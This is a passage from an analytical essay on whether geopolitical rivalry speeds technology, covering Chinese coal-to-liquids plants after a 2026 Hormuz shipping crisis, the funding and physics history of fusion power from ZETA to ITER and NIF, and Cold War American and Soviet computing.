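China has the only large coal-to-liquids industry built in this century. Most of its imported oil arrives by sea, on routes the American navy could block in a war, so great-power rivalry is a stronger motive for China than it was for the United States. The state company Shenhua opened a direct hydrogenation plant in Inner Mongolia at the end of 2008, and a larger Fischer–Tropsch plant in Ningxia followed in 2016.

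Strikes on Iran in early 2026 led to a war that disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Over the next six months, importers paid $330 billion more for oil and liquefied gas than prewar futures prices had implied (CREA, *What the Hormuz crisis has cost fossil fuel importers*, 2026). *Evolution of Energy Markets in 2026* (Gilchrist, 2026) reports that refined fuel was still expensive in late November, despite a security corridor through the strait.

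The shock has revived several Chinese projects. Bloomberg's *China revives coal-to-gas projects as energy security frays* (2026) describes a coal-to-gas venture due to start this year after lying dormant for more than a decade. The Edge Singapore reported that Sinopec, the country's biggest refiner, has restarted a stalled coal-to-chemicals project costing over $3 billion. In June an official in Inner Mongolia said the region was expanding coal-to-oil production.

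The Star's *China is replacing Middle East oil with Xinjiang coal* (2026) reported in May that construction had begun at Hami on a plant using the latest direct hydrogenation technology. The project includes its own mine, so it must have been planned well before the war.

Coal conversion is profitable at these prices. Baofeng, which owns about a third of China's capacity for making chemicals from coal, earned 9.73 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier (Mining Weekly's *China's coal-to-chemicals push pays off with record profits*). The pseudonymous blogger needsofthemany98, in *Coal Changes Jobs*, cites Chinese analysts who think coal-to-diesel breaks even with oil at $55–65 a barrel. This estimate is rough evidence, but oil passed $100 in the spring. The industry is still small next to China's needs. All the gas, liquids and chemicals China made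 from coal in 2024 could have replaced only about 6% of its oil and gas imports, according to The Financial Express' *China's top coal region to expand coal-to-oil output in energy security push* (2026).

If a new plant takes as long as Great Plains did, one started this spring will open in the second half of 2029. Oil may be cheap again by then. China is less exposed to that risk than the United States was, because it treats the plants as an emergency reserve and may keep them running at a loss. A better alternative could still make the plants unnecessary, as missiles did with nuclear-powered aircraft. Ma (2026) argues in *China's Energy Security Doesn't Run Through Hormuz* that coal will help China through this shock, but that electrification and moving away from coal will protect it better in the next one.

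| | Germany | South Africa | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone date (100,000 barrels a day) | By early 1944 | Early 1980s | Never; target was five times as much by 1987 | Late 2010s |
| Date without rivalry | Probably never, at the oil prices of the time | Unknown; the embargo was the main reason to build | Still not reached | Unknown; security was a main motive from the start |
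| Change in spending | 1.15 billion marks planned for ten plants from 1936 | From one plant to three | From small research budgets to $16.5 billion available, of which the SFC committed $1.7 billion | Rising; the 2026 war revived stalled projects |
| When rivalry or threat eased | Bombing stopped production in 1945; some plants later refined imported oil | Embargo ended in 1993; plants still run | Oil prices fell; Congress abolished the SFC | Has not eased |

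## Is money the obstacle? Fusion power

Chemists could make petrol from coal before any government paid for it on a large scale. Nobody has yet built a fusion power station, although the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all began trying around 1950. Supporters have argued for decades that fusion would have arrived by now if governments had funded it properly. If they are right, a strong enough rivalry could have produced it, but more money would have helped much less if the main difficulty was the physics and engineering.

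The two milestones for fusion power are an experiment that releases more fusion energy than it takes to heat the fuel and a power station that pays for itself.

### What a reactor has to achieve

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in useful numbers only at around 100 million degrees or more. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. The plasma also has to be dense enough and hold its heat for long enough. Physicists measure how well it holds heat by the confinement time, the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat escapes.

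Each reaction produces a neutron, which flies out, and a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy and stays to heat the plasma. The plasma ignites when the helium heating alone replaces the heat that escapes. The helium nuclei deliver n²⟨σv⟩E/4 to each cubic metre every second, and the plasma loses 3nT/τ. Ignition therefore requires

nTτ ≥ 12T² / (⟨σv⟩E)

Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T the temperature, τ the confinement time and E the energy of a helium nucleus. The term ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react at a given temperature. The left side is called the triple product. The right side is lowest at about 160 million degrees, or 14 keV in the energy units physicists use. At that temperature, the triple product must reach about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> keV·s/m³.

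A high triple product can be misleading because density and confinement time can make up for each other, but neither can make up for a low temperature (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*). An experiment at Sandia National Laboratories passed 10<sup>21</sup> at only 2.6 keV, which is far too cool for a reactor.

The simplest measure of success is the energy gain, Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into heating the plasma. Q = 1 is break-even. Helium produced by the reaction keeps a fifth of the fusion energy in the plasma, so at Q = 5 it heats the plasma as much as the heating equipment does, and at Q = 10 twice as much. ITER, an international experimental reactor under construction in southern France, is designed for Q = 10. A power station would need a higher Q, because Q leaves out the electricity that the heating equipment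 wastes.

### Secret programmes and the ZETA mistake

All three countries began in secret, partly because neutrons from a fusion reactor could make plutonium for bombs. They all tried the pinch, a device in which an electric current through the plasma creates a magnetic field that squeezes it. In each country the plasma buckled and broke up within millionths of a second.

Some of these machines gave off neutrons, which looked like evidence of fusion. In 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet bomb project, visited Britain with Khrushchev and surprised his hosts at the Harwell laboratory with a lecture on Soviet fusion research. He warned that the neutrons from Soviet pinches had not come from hot plasma. American researchers had reached the same conclusion in secret.

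Harwell nevertheless made the same mistake. Its new fusion machine, ZETA, the largest in the world, began running in August 1957 and was soon producing about a million neutrons per pulse. The team estimated a temperature of up to 5 million degrees, hot enough for fusion to explain the neutrons. Newspapers compared the result with Sputnik, and some accused the Americans of holding up the announcement to protect their prestige. In January 1958 Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from fusion. Lyman Spitzer, who led the work at Princeton, calculated that ZETA could not have heated its plasma that fast. By May the British had withdrawn the claim. Instabilities had accelerated a small number of particles, which produced the neutrons.

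That September, at a United Nations conference in Geneva, the three countries published most of what they had been hiding. Researchers could then see that they had spent years on similar machines and run into the same instabilities. The secret period had at least attracted money. According to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history written for the Congressional Research Service, American funding rose from $13 million in 1954 to $167 million in 1959, in 2000 dollars. It reached $197 million in 1960 but fell to $122 million by 1964.

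### A Soviet result that the West did not believe

One of the 2,100 papers at Geneva described what historians usually count as the first tokamak, according to ITER's *Which was the first "tokamak"—or was it "tokomag"?*. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that holds the plasma with external magnets and a current through the plasma itself. Few people outside the Soviet Union paid much attention to the design for ten years.

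In August 1968 Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, told a conference near Novosibirsk that his T-3 tokamak had held a plasma at more than 10 million degrees for 10 to 20 thousandths of a second. ITER's *August 1968* recounts that the plasma in Princeton's stellarator, a design that relies on external magnets alone, had never exceeded 1 million degrees or kept its heat for more than a thousandth of a second. Melvin Gottlieb, Princeton's director, told Artsimovich that the figures were impossible and that he must have measured a few unusually fast electrons.

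Artsimovich responded by inviting a British team to check. Scientists at the Culham laboratory had a new way to measure a plasma's temperature. They fired a laser into it and measured how much the moving electrons spread the wavelengths of the scattered light. Four scientists and a technician took five tonnes of equipment to Moscow in the spring of 1969 and got their first clear signal on 22 July. *Nature* held its centenary issue for the results (ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War*). The published paper, *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), gave temperatures of up to 1 keV, or about 12 million degrees.

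Princeton converted its stellarator into a tokamak, which matched T-3 six months later, and laboratories in France, Japan and West Germany also took up the design (ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*). Other laboratories adopted it because T-3 was so far ahead of its competitors, although its triple product was about 5,000 times too small for ignition even on the most generous reading of its figures.

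This is a strong case for exchange between rivals. Under full secrecy, Princeton might have spent several more years on a weaker machine. But publication alone was not enough. Soviet tokamak results had been public since 1958, yet they changed American plans only after outsiders measured the plasma themselves.

Exchange also had a drawback. Most of the world's fusion funding went into one design, the tokamak, much as nuclear power had settled on the light-water reactor. By 1998 Congress was asking whether the tokamak was the most promising technology. Fusion alone can't show how much harm secrecy does in general, and statistical studies provide a better test.

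### What each budget was supposed to buy

Few governments have written down how much sooner a technology would arrive with more money. The US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) did so in its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which gave a date for a demonstration reactor under each of five funding levels, called Logics. The costs are in 1978 dollars and run from 1978 until the reactor would start up.

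| Logic | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| I: research at a steady level | Possibly never | Not given |
| II: moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV: accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V: maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Up to a point, going faster would have been cheaper, because the government would have paid running costs for fewer years. The exception was Logic V, a true crash programme, which would have cost $5.4 billion more than Logic IV and finished three years sooner.

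Congress provided about $4.5 billion from 1978 to 1998, or 29% of the Logic III plan, according to Rowberg's figures converted to 1978 dollars. Funding was slightly above the Logic II level in 1978 and 1979, then fell below even that. In 1988 the programme received about $190 million, compared with $879 million under Logic III.

The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 set targets of 1990 for an engineering test device and 2000 for a demonstration reactor. In 1979, the Department of Energy had estimated that meeting the 2000 target would cost $11.9 billion, but Congress never appropriated the money. Fusion budgets fell steeply from 1985, when oil was becoming cheap, and Congress cut them by another third in 1996.

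Fusion, like synthetic fuel, was funded out of fear of shortage, and rivalry with the Soviet Union did little to protect fusion's budget. Rowberg found that foreign competition had not influenced Congress's fusion budgets since the late 1960s. From 1951 to 2000 the United States spent $15.8 billion (in 2000 dollars) on magnetic fusion, while Apollo cost several times as much.

### Would the money have been enough?

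The best evidence for the underfunding argument is the machines that were never built or used. Logic III included a reactor to test ignition, starting up in 1985, but the United States never built it. In 1986 it finished a $372 million machine at Livermore, California, designed to trap plasma between magnetic "mirrors", but closed it without running an experiment. Progress was fast while researchers could keep building larger tokamaks, whose fusion power rose by a factor of nearly a trillion in 30 years. The European machine JET set the tokamak record for Q, a little over 0.6, in 1997, and the record still stood when Wurzel and Hsu compiled their figures in 2025. JET's later campaigns reached only 0.33 and 0.37, but they were designed for longer pulses, not to break the record.

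But some projects that got their money also fell short. In 1976 ERDA expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton to burn deuterium and tritium from mid-1981 and to reach break-even. TFTR produced its first plasma in December 1982 but did not use that fuel until December 1993, and its Q peaked at a little under 0.3. Tokamak researchers had discovered in the early 1980s that a plasma holds its heat less well the harder they heat it, which ERDA's planners had not allowed for.

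The planners also underestimated costs. They expected the demonstration reactor, which was supposed to supply electricity, to cost $1.2 billion, or roughly $5–6 billion today. ITER will not generate any electricity, yet *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors put the cost of Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion. Dividing the work among many countries accounts for some of ITER's cost, but it is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A government that had funded Logic III in full would probably have spent the whole budget long before it had a reactor.

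Spending in other countries also counts against the simplest version of the argument. In 1976 the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort, measured in staff time. If spending followed the same proportion, the world spent roughly $13 billion between 1978 and 1998, not far short of the Logic III total. But the money went into parallel national programmes and three large tokamaks of the same generation, TFTR, JET and Japan's JT-60. Although the participants learned from each other, no government went on to pay for the next, larger machine.

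The hardest work may still lie ahead. ERDA listed 21 requirements for a demonstration reactor and classed 17 of them as engineering or technology. The neutrons from fusion damage the reactor's walls, and nobody has a source strong enough to test materials for a full working life of that bombardment. Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature, so a power station must make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium. No one has yet run such a system at full scale. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) describes the triple product as only one of many equally important factors in whether fusion becomes commercial.

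Both explanations are therefore partly right. If the ignition test reactor had been funded and then delayed by 12 years, as TFTR's use of tritium was, it would have run in about 1997. ITER plans to start burning the same fuel in 2039. Lack of money may have delayed that experiment by about 40 years, although the 1980s design might well have failed to ignite. A working power station in 1998 would have been much less likely, even with the money.

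A forecaster can check whether money is the limit by asking what the next large payment would buy. For the atomic bomb, it was mostly factories for processes that scientists already understood, while for fusion it was a machine whose results would decide whether the next one could be built. ERDA's dates for fusion changed with the budget because its planners assumed good results at every step. Private spending on AI is already so large that AI mostly lacks the shortage of money that fusion had, so public money would make less difference.

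### A reactor built by rivals

In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in Geneva to promote international cooperation on fusion. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community began designing ITER together in 1988. Congress pulled the United States out in 1998, partly because it doubted that the other partners would pay their share. The United States rejoined in 2003 and in 2006 signed an agreement to build ITER with the European Union, Russia, Japan, China, South Korea and India.

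The partners then expected a first plasma in 2016. Under the schedule ITER announced in 2024, research starts in 2034 and deuterium–tritium operation in 2039, 54 years after the Geneva summit. Each partner makes components at home so that its own industry learns how to make them, so parts from different continents must fit together. In 2022 engineers found that sections of the vacuum vessel did not match closely enough to weld and that some cooling pipes had cracks.

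Assembly has gone better since. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of the nine modules that form the plasma chamber, almost six months ahead of schedule (World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026)). Europe delivered its last section of the chamber in October (World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026)). In November workers installed the seventh module, which weighed 1,400 tonnes and had less than 5 centimetres of clearance on each side, and the last two are due by mid-2027 (Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026)). Russia still takes part despite European sanctions (Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026)).

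*How Geopolitics is Changing the Economics of Innovation* (Chatterji and Murray, 2025) describes a growing view that ITER starved national research programmes of funding and so slowed fusion down. American fusion budgets fit this view poorly, because they had been falling for two decades before the 2006 ITER agreement. ITER has been slow, but it exists because no member was willing to pay for such a machine alone.

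### Ignition at a weapons laboratory

The first experiment to pass break-even used lasers rather than a tokamak. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore fires 192 beams at a small metal cylinder containing a capsule of deuterium and tritium. X-rays from the cylinder crush the capsule, and the fuel burns before it can fly apart. On 5 December 2022, about 2 megajoules of laser light released about 3 megajoules of fusion energy, a Q of 1.5. By April 2025, the record Q was 4.13, and eight shots had passed break-even.

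NIF exists because of nuclear weapons. GAO reported in 1979 that the government intended to pursue this kind of fusion mainly for weapons purposes until it had proved scientifically feasible. GAO agreed that a separate civilian programme was not yet needed. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and NIF, which cost about $3.5 billion, lets physicists study the conditions inside a hydrogen bomb without exploding one. NIF is the clearest example of rivalry paying for a fusion milestone. Without NIF, the first experiment to break even would probably have been a magnetic one, perhaps in the late 2020s or the 2030s.

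NIF also shows that money does not guarantee that a project will meet its schedule. The laser was complete in 2009, and its managers planned to reach ignition by 2012. They had the machine and the staff but needed ten more years, because the capsules did not implode as the computer models had predicted.

The result has contributed less to generating electricity. NIF's lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so even the record 2025 shot produced only about 3% as much energy as it used. A power station of this type would need far more efficient lasers, a much higher gain and several shots a second, whereas NIF fires at most a few times a day.

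### The new competition

Governments are again treating fusion as a national asset. Chatterji and Murray argue that countries increasingly want to control a technology from the first idea to mass production, and use fusion as one of three examples. The United States, they write, has mostly let private companies choose their own designs, with grants that included $46 million for eight companies planning pilot plants. China has concentrated public money on tokamaks. They expect competition over supplies such as superconducting tape, which is used to make stronger magnets. They also warn that closing off research could slow it, especially in fields that still need scientific breakthroughs. Their evidence consists of descriptions of cases, and they do not measure whether control makes a technology arrive sooner or later.

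China set up a state fusion company in July 2025 with capital of 15 billion yuan, about $2.1 billion. It is building a tokamak called BEST in Hefei and plans to finish it in 2027. In January 2025 an older Chinese tokamak, EAST, held a hot plasma for 1,066 seconds. A commission organised by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington research group, used China's progress to argue for $10 billion of American public money. The Department of Energy published a plan in October 2025 for commercial fusion in the mid-2030s.

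Most of the new Western money is private. By mid-2025 fusion companies worldwide had raised nearly $10 billion, according to their trade association. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best funded, is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston and said in 2025 that it would pass break-even in 2027. Google has agreed to buy electricity from the company's first power station. Microsoft has a contract with another American company, Helion, for power from 2028. These customers mainly want electricity for data centres, so they are responding more to the AI boom than to fear of Chinese fusion.

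The companies' published results are still far from what a reactor needs. Tokamak Energy, a British firm, has reached a triple product of 6.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and ignition requires nearly 500 times as much. SPARC would make a much larger jump, and its results will be the best test yet of whether private money and better magnets can overcome the difficulties that delayed earlier machines.

Europe has responded with plans. France announced a ten-year fusion strategy in November 2026 (World Nuclear News, *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development*, 2026). On 2 December the European Commission said it wanted rules, finance and an industrial base in place by 2034 so that companies could build the first commercial plants. Feore points out that 2034 is not a target date for generating electricity.

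The competition has clearly raised spending, especially in China, but no country has yet reached a fusion milestone sooner because of it. As with the new Moon race, forecasters should wait until a machine meets its target date before concluding that competition has saved any time.

| | First experiment to pass break-even | Power station that pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone date | December 2022 | Not yet reached |
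| Date without rivalry | About 2027 to 2040, probably in a magnetic machine | Unknown; no sign that rivalry has brought it closer |
| Change in spending | About $3.5 billion to build NIF, from the weapons budget | US magnetic fusion funding peaked at $815 million in 1977 (2000 dollars), mainly over energy fears; since 2025 China has put $2.1 billion into a state company |
| When rivalry eased | NIF went ahead after the Cold War, to maintain weapons without testing them | Rivals shared results from 1958 and designed ITER together from 1988; US funding kept falling |

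## What military orders and trade bans do: Cold War computing

Unlike fusion power, which nobody has yet sold, computers had a paying customer almost from the start. The American armed forces wanted machines that did not exist and would pay almost any price for the first ones. Cold War computing is the strongest case for the claim that rivalry speeds up technology. It also allows a comparison with the Soviet Union, which was in the same contest and began only a year or two behind the United States but ended up five to ten years behind.

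Prototypes in this field often appeared quickly and cheaply, so the milestone here is the date when ordinary organisations could buy the technology.

### SAGE and what IBM learned from it

In 1944 the US Navy asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft. Jay Forrester led the work on its computer. He decided that analog machines, which represent quantities as voltages, would respond too slowly to a pilot, and in 1946 he switched to a digital design called Whirlwind. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), his cost estimate rose from $875,000 to almost $3 million by 1947. The Navy's research office planned to cut the project's annual budget from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951.

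Whirlwind survived because of the Soviet atomic test of August 1949. George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired an Air Force committee on air defence, realised that the machine might track incoming bombers. The Air Force eventually spent $13.8 million on it, compared with the Navy's $3.6 million. Forrester's team used that money to replace the machine's unreliable storage tubes with a grid of tiny magnetic rings, or cores, each storing one binary digit. Core memory replaced every other kind within about five years and remained the standard until 1973.

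The Air Force then ordered a whole network, called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). Radars sent their readings over telephone lines to 23 centres, where computers combined them into one picture of the sky. Each centre had two computers built by IBM, one running and one in reserve. The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998) puts the equipment at each centre at 250 tons and more than 49,000 vacuum tubes. The first centre opened in 1958 and the last in 1963. SAGE cost $8–12 billion, and even the lower figure is nearly a third of what Apollo cost. By the time SAGE was complete, the main threat came from missiles, which it could not stop.

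The SAGE network did far more for IBM than for air defence. IBM says the project brought in 80% of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955 and occupied more than 7,000 of its employees by 1958. How much IBM earned in total is less clear. The National Research Council says over $500 million, but IBM's own figures of 56 machines at $30 million each would come to about $1.7 billion.

IBM also gained skills it could use elsewhere. In the summer of 1954, according to History of Computer Communications, its engineers were struggling to give a commercial computer, the 702, enough memory. The next large model, the 704, used an improved version of SAGE's core memory. In 1964 IBM released Sabre, an airline reservation system that drew on SAGE technology. By 1963 the organisation that wrote SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 people, 6,000 of whom had left for other employers. Its policy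 was not to match outside salary offers. Economists call such benefits spillovers, because they reach firms or fields other than the one paid to do the research.

Businesses would have bought computers without military orders. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400-series machines, meant for routine data processing, between 1960 and 1963. It is less clear when businesses could have bought real-time computing, in which a machine responds to events as they happen. AT&T's telephone research was mostly for civilian purposes, and the company put its first computer-controlled exchange into service in 1963. That suggests an airline could have had a reservation system like Sabre by about 1967 to 1970, which would mean the SAGE air-defense system sped up its arrival by three to six years. The gain may have been larger, because the Defense Department paid for about a quarter of the transistor research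 at AT&T's Bell Laboratories in the 1950s.

### Who bought the first chips

The Defense Department deserves little credit for inventing the integrated circuit, or chip, which puts many transistors on one piece of material. The Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age* nonetheless credited the department's policy with both the chip's invention and its growth. The Army, Navy and Air Force each paid for a different way of shrinking electronics, none of which was the chip, and the Army spent $26 million on its version (Slomovic 1988, *Anteing Up*). Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first chip in 1958 without government money, though he knew the military was interested. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to mass-produce it the next year. Trying several approaches at once helped the Manhattan Project but achieved little here.

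Government orders helped the early chip industry grow. Early chips were expensive, and private buyers doubted their reliability. IBM, then the largest private customer for semiconductors, decided against chips for its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II missile. The Apollo computer needed 200,000 Fairchild chips, and according to the Computer History Museum it was the largest user of chips until Minuteman overtook it in 1965.

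| Year | Chips sold ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% |

The average price of a chip fell from about $50 in 1962 to a little over $2 in 1968. In April 1962 the MIT laboratory designing the Apollo computer paid Fairchild $29.10 each for 200 chips, while Texas Instruments was charging $1,000 for hand-built ones, according to EEJournal.

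Military orders lower chip prices because chipmakers learn to make fewer faulty chips as they produce more. Slomovic reports that the price per bit of one kind of memory chip in the 1970s fell to 68% of its previous level each time total output doubled. By the end of 1964, manufacturers had sold $61 million worth of chips, only $7 million of it to private buyers. Without government purchases, they would have had about a ninth of the production experience, or roughly three fewer doublings. At the 68% rate, chips would have cost about three times as much. This estimate is crude because it counts dollars instead of chips, and it probably understates the effect because private buyers would have bought fewer chips at the higher price.

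The government also paid firms while work was in progress, which gave small firms cash. It insisted on a second supplier for each design, so know-how passed between competitors.

A start-up called Scientific Data Systems shipped the first commercial computer with chips in 1964, and RCA was the first to use them on a large scale, in late 1965. IBM, the most important customer, waited until 1969, even though government orders had already brought the price down. Given IBM's caution, large-scale commercial use would probably have begun between 1967 and 1971 without military orders, which means rivalry sped it up by two to six years.

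From 1967, private buyers bought more than half of all chips. According to Slomovic, the government's share of the whole semiconductor market peaked at 48% in 1960 and fell to 12% by 1977. (Ruttan's higher figure for 1960 also counts defence-related orders.) As this share fell, military money had much less influence. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, came out of work for a calculator company. By 1979 the Pentagon had so much trouble getting advanced chips that it started its own programme to develop them. The programme's cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion, and Intel refused to take part, partly because it feared that security rules would restrict what it could sell. By 1988 only one aircraft was receiving the new chips.

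### Time-sharing and the ARPANET

The Pentagon founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, in response to Sputnik. The psychologist J.C.R. Licklider opened its computing office in 1962. He wanted people to work directly with computers. Time-sharing, in which a large machine switches between users so fast that each seems to have it to themselves, made that affordable. The National Science Foundation had already paid for an early time-sharing system at MIT, which was working in 1961. ARPA gave Project MAC, the successor to that system, $25 million between 1963 and 1970. Licklider justified the project to the military as research on command and control, though his own aims were much broader.

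IBM would not modify its computers for Project MAC, so MIT bought from General Electric. The early results changed IBM's mind, and by 1967 twenty firms were competing to sell time-shared computing in a market worth $20 million. Two organisations besides MIT had built time-sharing systems before Project MAC began, so the business would probably have appeared by the early 1970s without the project, and ARPA's money brought it forward by perhaps three to five years.

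The ARPANET began in 1966, when Robert Taylor, who ran the office, wanted its researchers to share each other's expensive computers. It used packet switching, which cuts a message into small pieces that carry their own address and travel separately. Paul Baran of RAND had proposed this in the early 1960s so that a network could survive a nuclear attack. Donald Davies had the same idea independently at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1965. According to Taylor, engineers at Bell Laboratories said in 1967 that "packet switching wouldn't work", and IBM and Control Data did not bid for the contract. A small Massachusetts firm, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, won it. The first site came online in September 1969, and nearly 100 were online by 1975.

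The British work makes it likely that somebody would have built a packet network by the early or middle 1970s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* also concedes that the internet might have come without ARPA. Companies could build networks, and by the mid-1980s, the National Research Council notes, hundreds of thousands of IBM employees exchanged email on a system that owed little to academic research. But these company systems were private, and their success made their owners less interested in an open one. Commercial demand would have produced several incompatible networks at about the same time, and a single network open to anyone might have come a decade later or not at all.

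The ARPANET's link to rivalry is weaker than SAGE's. The United States created ARPA out of fear of the Soviet Union, but the ARPANET was not a response to a Soviet network, and ARPA encouraged its researchers to publish their results.

### The Soviet machines

Soviet engineers began building a computer called the MESM in 1948 and had it working in 1951, two years after the first British machine of its type and one year after the first American ones. It was the first in continental Europe. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production. The gap then widened, as these dates from *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) show.

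| | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer that stores its own program | 1950 | 1951 | 1 year |
| Large transistor computer | 1958 | Late 1964 | About 6 years |
| Medium-sized computer using chips | Late 1965 | 1972–73 | About 7 years |

Later estimates of the Soviet lag varied by type of equipment. In the late 1970s Western experts told Time magazine that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind and not closing the gap. In 1988 an American expert panel put the lag at about five to ten years in many computer technologies.

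Goodman attributes the first part of the lag to a choice by the Soviet military, which could have demanded better computers but did not make them a priority. Designers favoured analog machines, which suited the country's electronics industry. No Soviet firm had a sales force like IBM's, which visited offices with adding machines and cash registers. Even the space programme had very little computing available. Over about 15 years, factories built perhaps 3,000 units of the most important early model, the M-20, including its transistor version.

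By the 1960s Soviet planners wanted a family of compatible computers, so that an organisation could move to a larger model without rewriting its programs. Two ministries built competing families. The Ministry of the Radio Industry's Ural-10 series was hard to program and probably sold fewer than 1,000 machines. The Ministry of Instrument Construction followed with a family that used the instructions of IBM's System/360, but its circuits were not good enough to run IBM's programs properly.

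Secrecy made the duplication worse, and many specialists repeated work that others had already done at home or abroad. Travel restrictions kept most specialists from meeting foreign colleagues, and political restrictions kept imported knowledge from spreading inside the country. Users wrote their own software and altered their machines until even owners of the same model could not exchange programs.

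The Soviet government decided in stages to copy IBM. Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, which first led the new project, praised the System/360 in a 1966 report. In February 1967 the ministry gave the lead to another design bureau, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. The CIA thought the final choice came in 1969, when five East European countries joined. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reported that a senior official had leaked such a plan about five years before that. East Germany was already copying IBM and pressed for its design. The main attraction was software on which IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars.

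The resulting machines, called Ryad, arrived late. Factories sent the first small batch back for redesign within two months, and the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* described the effort as "in serious trouble" and at least three years behind schedule. Goodman found that copying the System/360 took as long as IBM had taken to create it.

Copying IBM's computers probably got usable machines to Soviet offices sooner than another design like the Ural-10 would have. According to Goodman, the Ryad computers gave offices disk storage and printers that handled Cyrillic text, and several thousand were running by 1979. Some historians regard the copying as a blunder that ended original Soviet research, but Goodman shows that work on other designs continued. Copying also kept the industry behind, because the next Ryad models copied IBM's next family.

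### How much did the trade bans matter?

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their limits on sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. According to *Terms for Soviet access to Western computer technology* (1988), CoCom lifted its restrictions on a computing technology after about five years on average. A country that relied entirely on legal purchases would therefore have been about five years behind, which is close to the Soviet lag that observers estimated. Despite this match, the history suggests that the lag was due mostly to Soviet organisation.

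Soviet computing first fell behind in a technology that the West barely concealed. Knowledge of how to make transistors spread quickly through Western countries and their published literature, yet Soviet transistor computers came six years late. Later controls still let some technology through. East European countries legally bought small and medium-sized System/360 machines with their software and joined IBM's main users' group, and Soviet agents smuggled out whole systems.

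East Germany and Hungary are the best comparison with the Soviet Union because they faced the same Western controls. Goodman thought their computing may have been more capable for their size than Soviet computing, and suggested that greater contact with Western specialists was one reason. So Moscow's own travel rules probably did some of the damage that people blame on CoCom's controls.

Soviet users also got little out of the machines they had. A research institute in Uzbekistan ran its Ryad computer for three hours a day, against a norm of fifteen, in a room with no air conditioning. Some repairs took a year. Planners judged factories by the number of processors they made, so managers had no reason to care whether customers could use the machines. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* concludes that a country's gains from imported technology depend above all on whether it can spread the technology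 beyond a few showcase sites and build on it.

CoCom did restrict access to the largest machines. In the late 1970s Washington blocked the sale of a $13 million computer, and the Soviet Union made nothing that could replace it. The 1988 panel argued that the gap had become so wide that acquiring certain Western production technology would now help the Soviet Union enormously. If so, controls mattered more at the end than at the beginning. A panel of the National Academies said it could not yet assess the effect of recent changes to the controls. Controls probably explain one to three years of the lag in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for the most powerful machines, and domestic organisation explains the rest. This split is a judgement, since nobody has measured it.

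The trade bans delayed a country that was already behind, so they had no effect on when the technology first arrived. The effect of today's American controls on AI chips also depends on how well Chinese firms can use and spread what they already have.

### Why only one side sped up

The United States ordered computers because it feared Soviet bombers. The Soviet government also feared the United States, but its military spent its money elsewhere for most of the 1950s and gave computing serious attention only as economic planners became alarmed about slowing growth.

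American suppliers could also sell what they had learned to other customers. IBM applied its air-defence experience to work for airlines, MIT licensed core memory to a dozen companies, and programmers changed jobs. Soviet factories sold to the customers that planners assigned to them, and much military work stayed secret. Without the rivalry, the Soviet Union might have bought or licensed American machines, as Western Europe did. That could have given it medium-sized computers with chips between about 1969 and 1973, even allowing for slower American progress. It actually got them in 1972–73, so the rivalry saved almost no time and may have delayed them by as much as four years.

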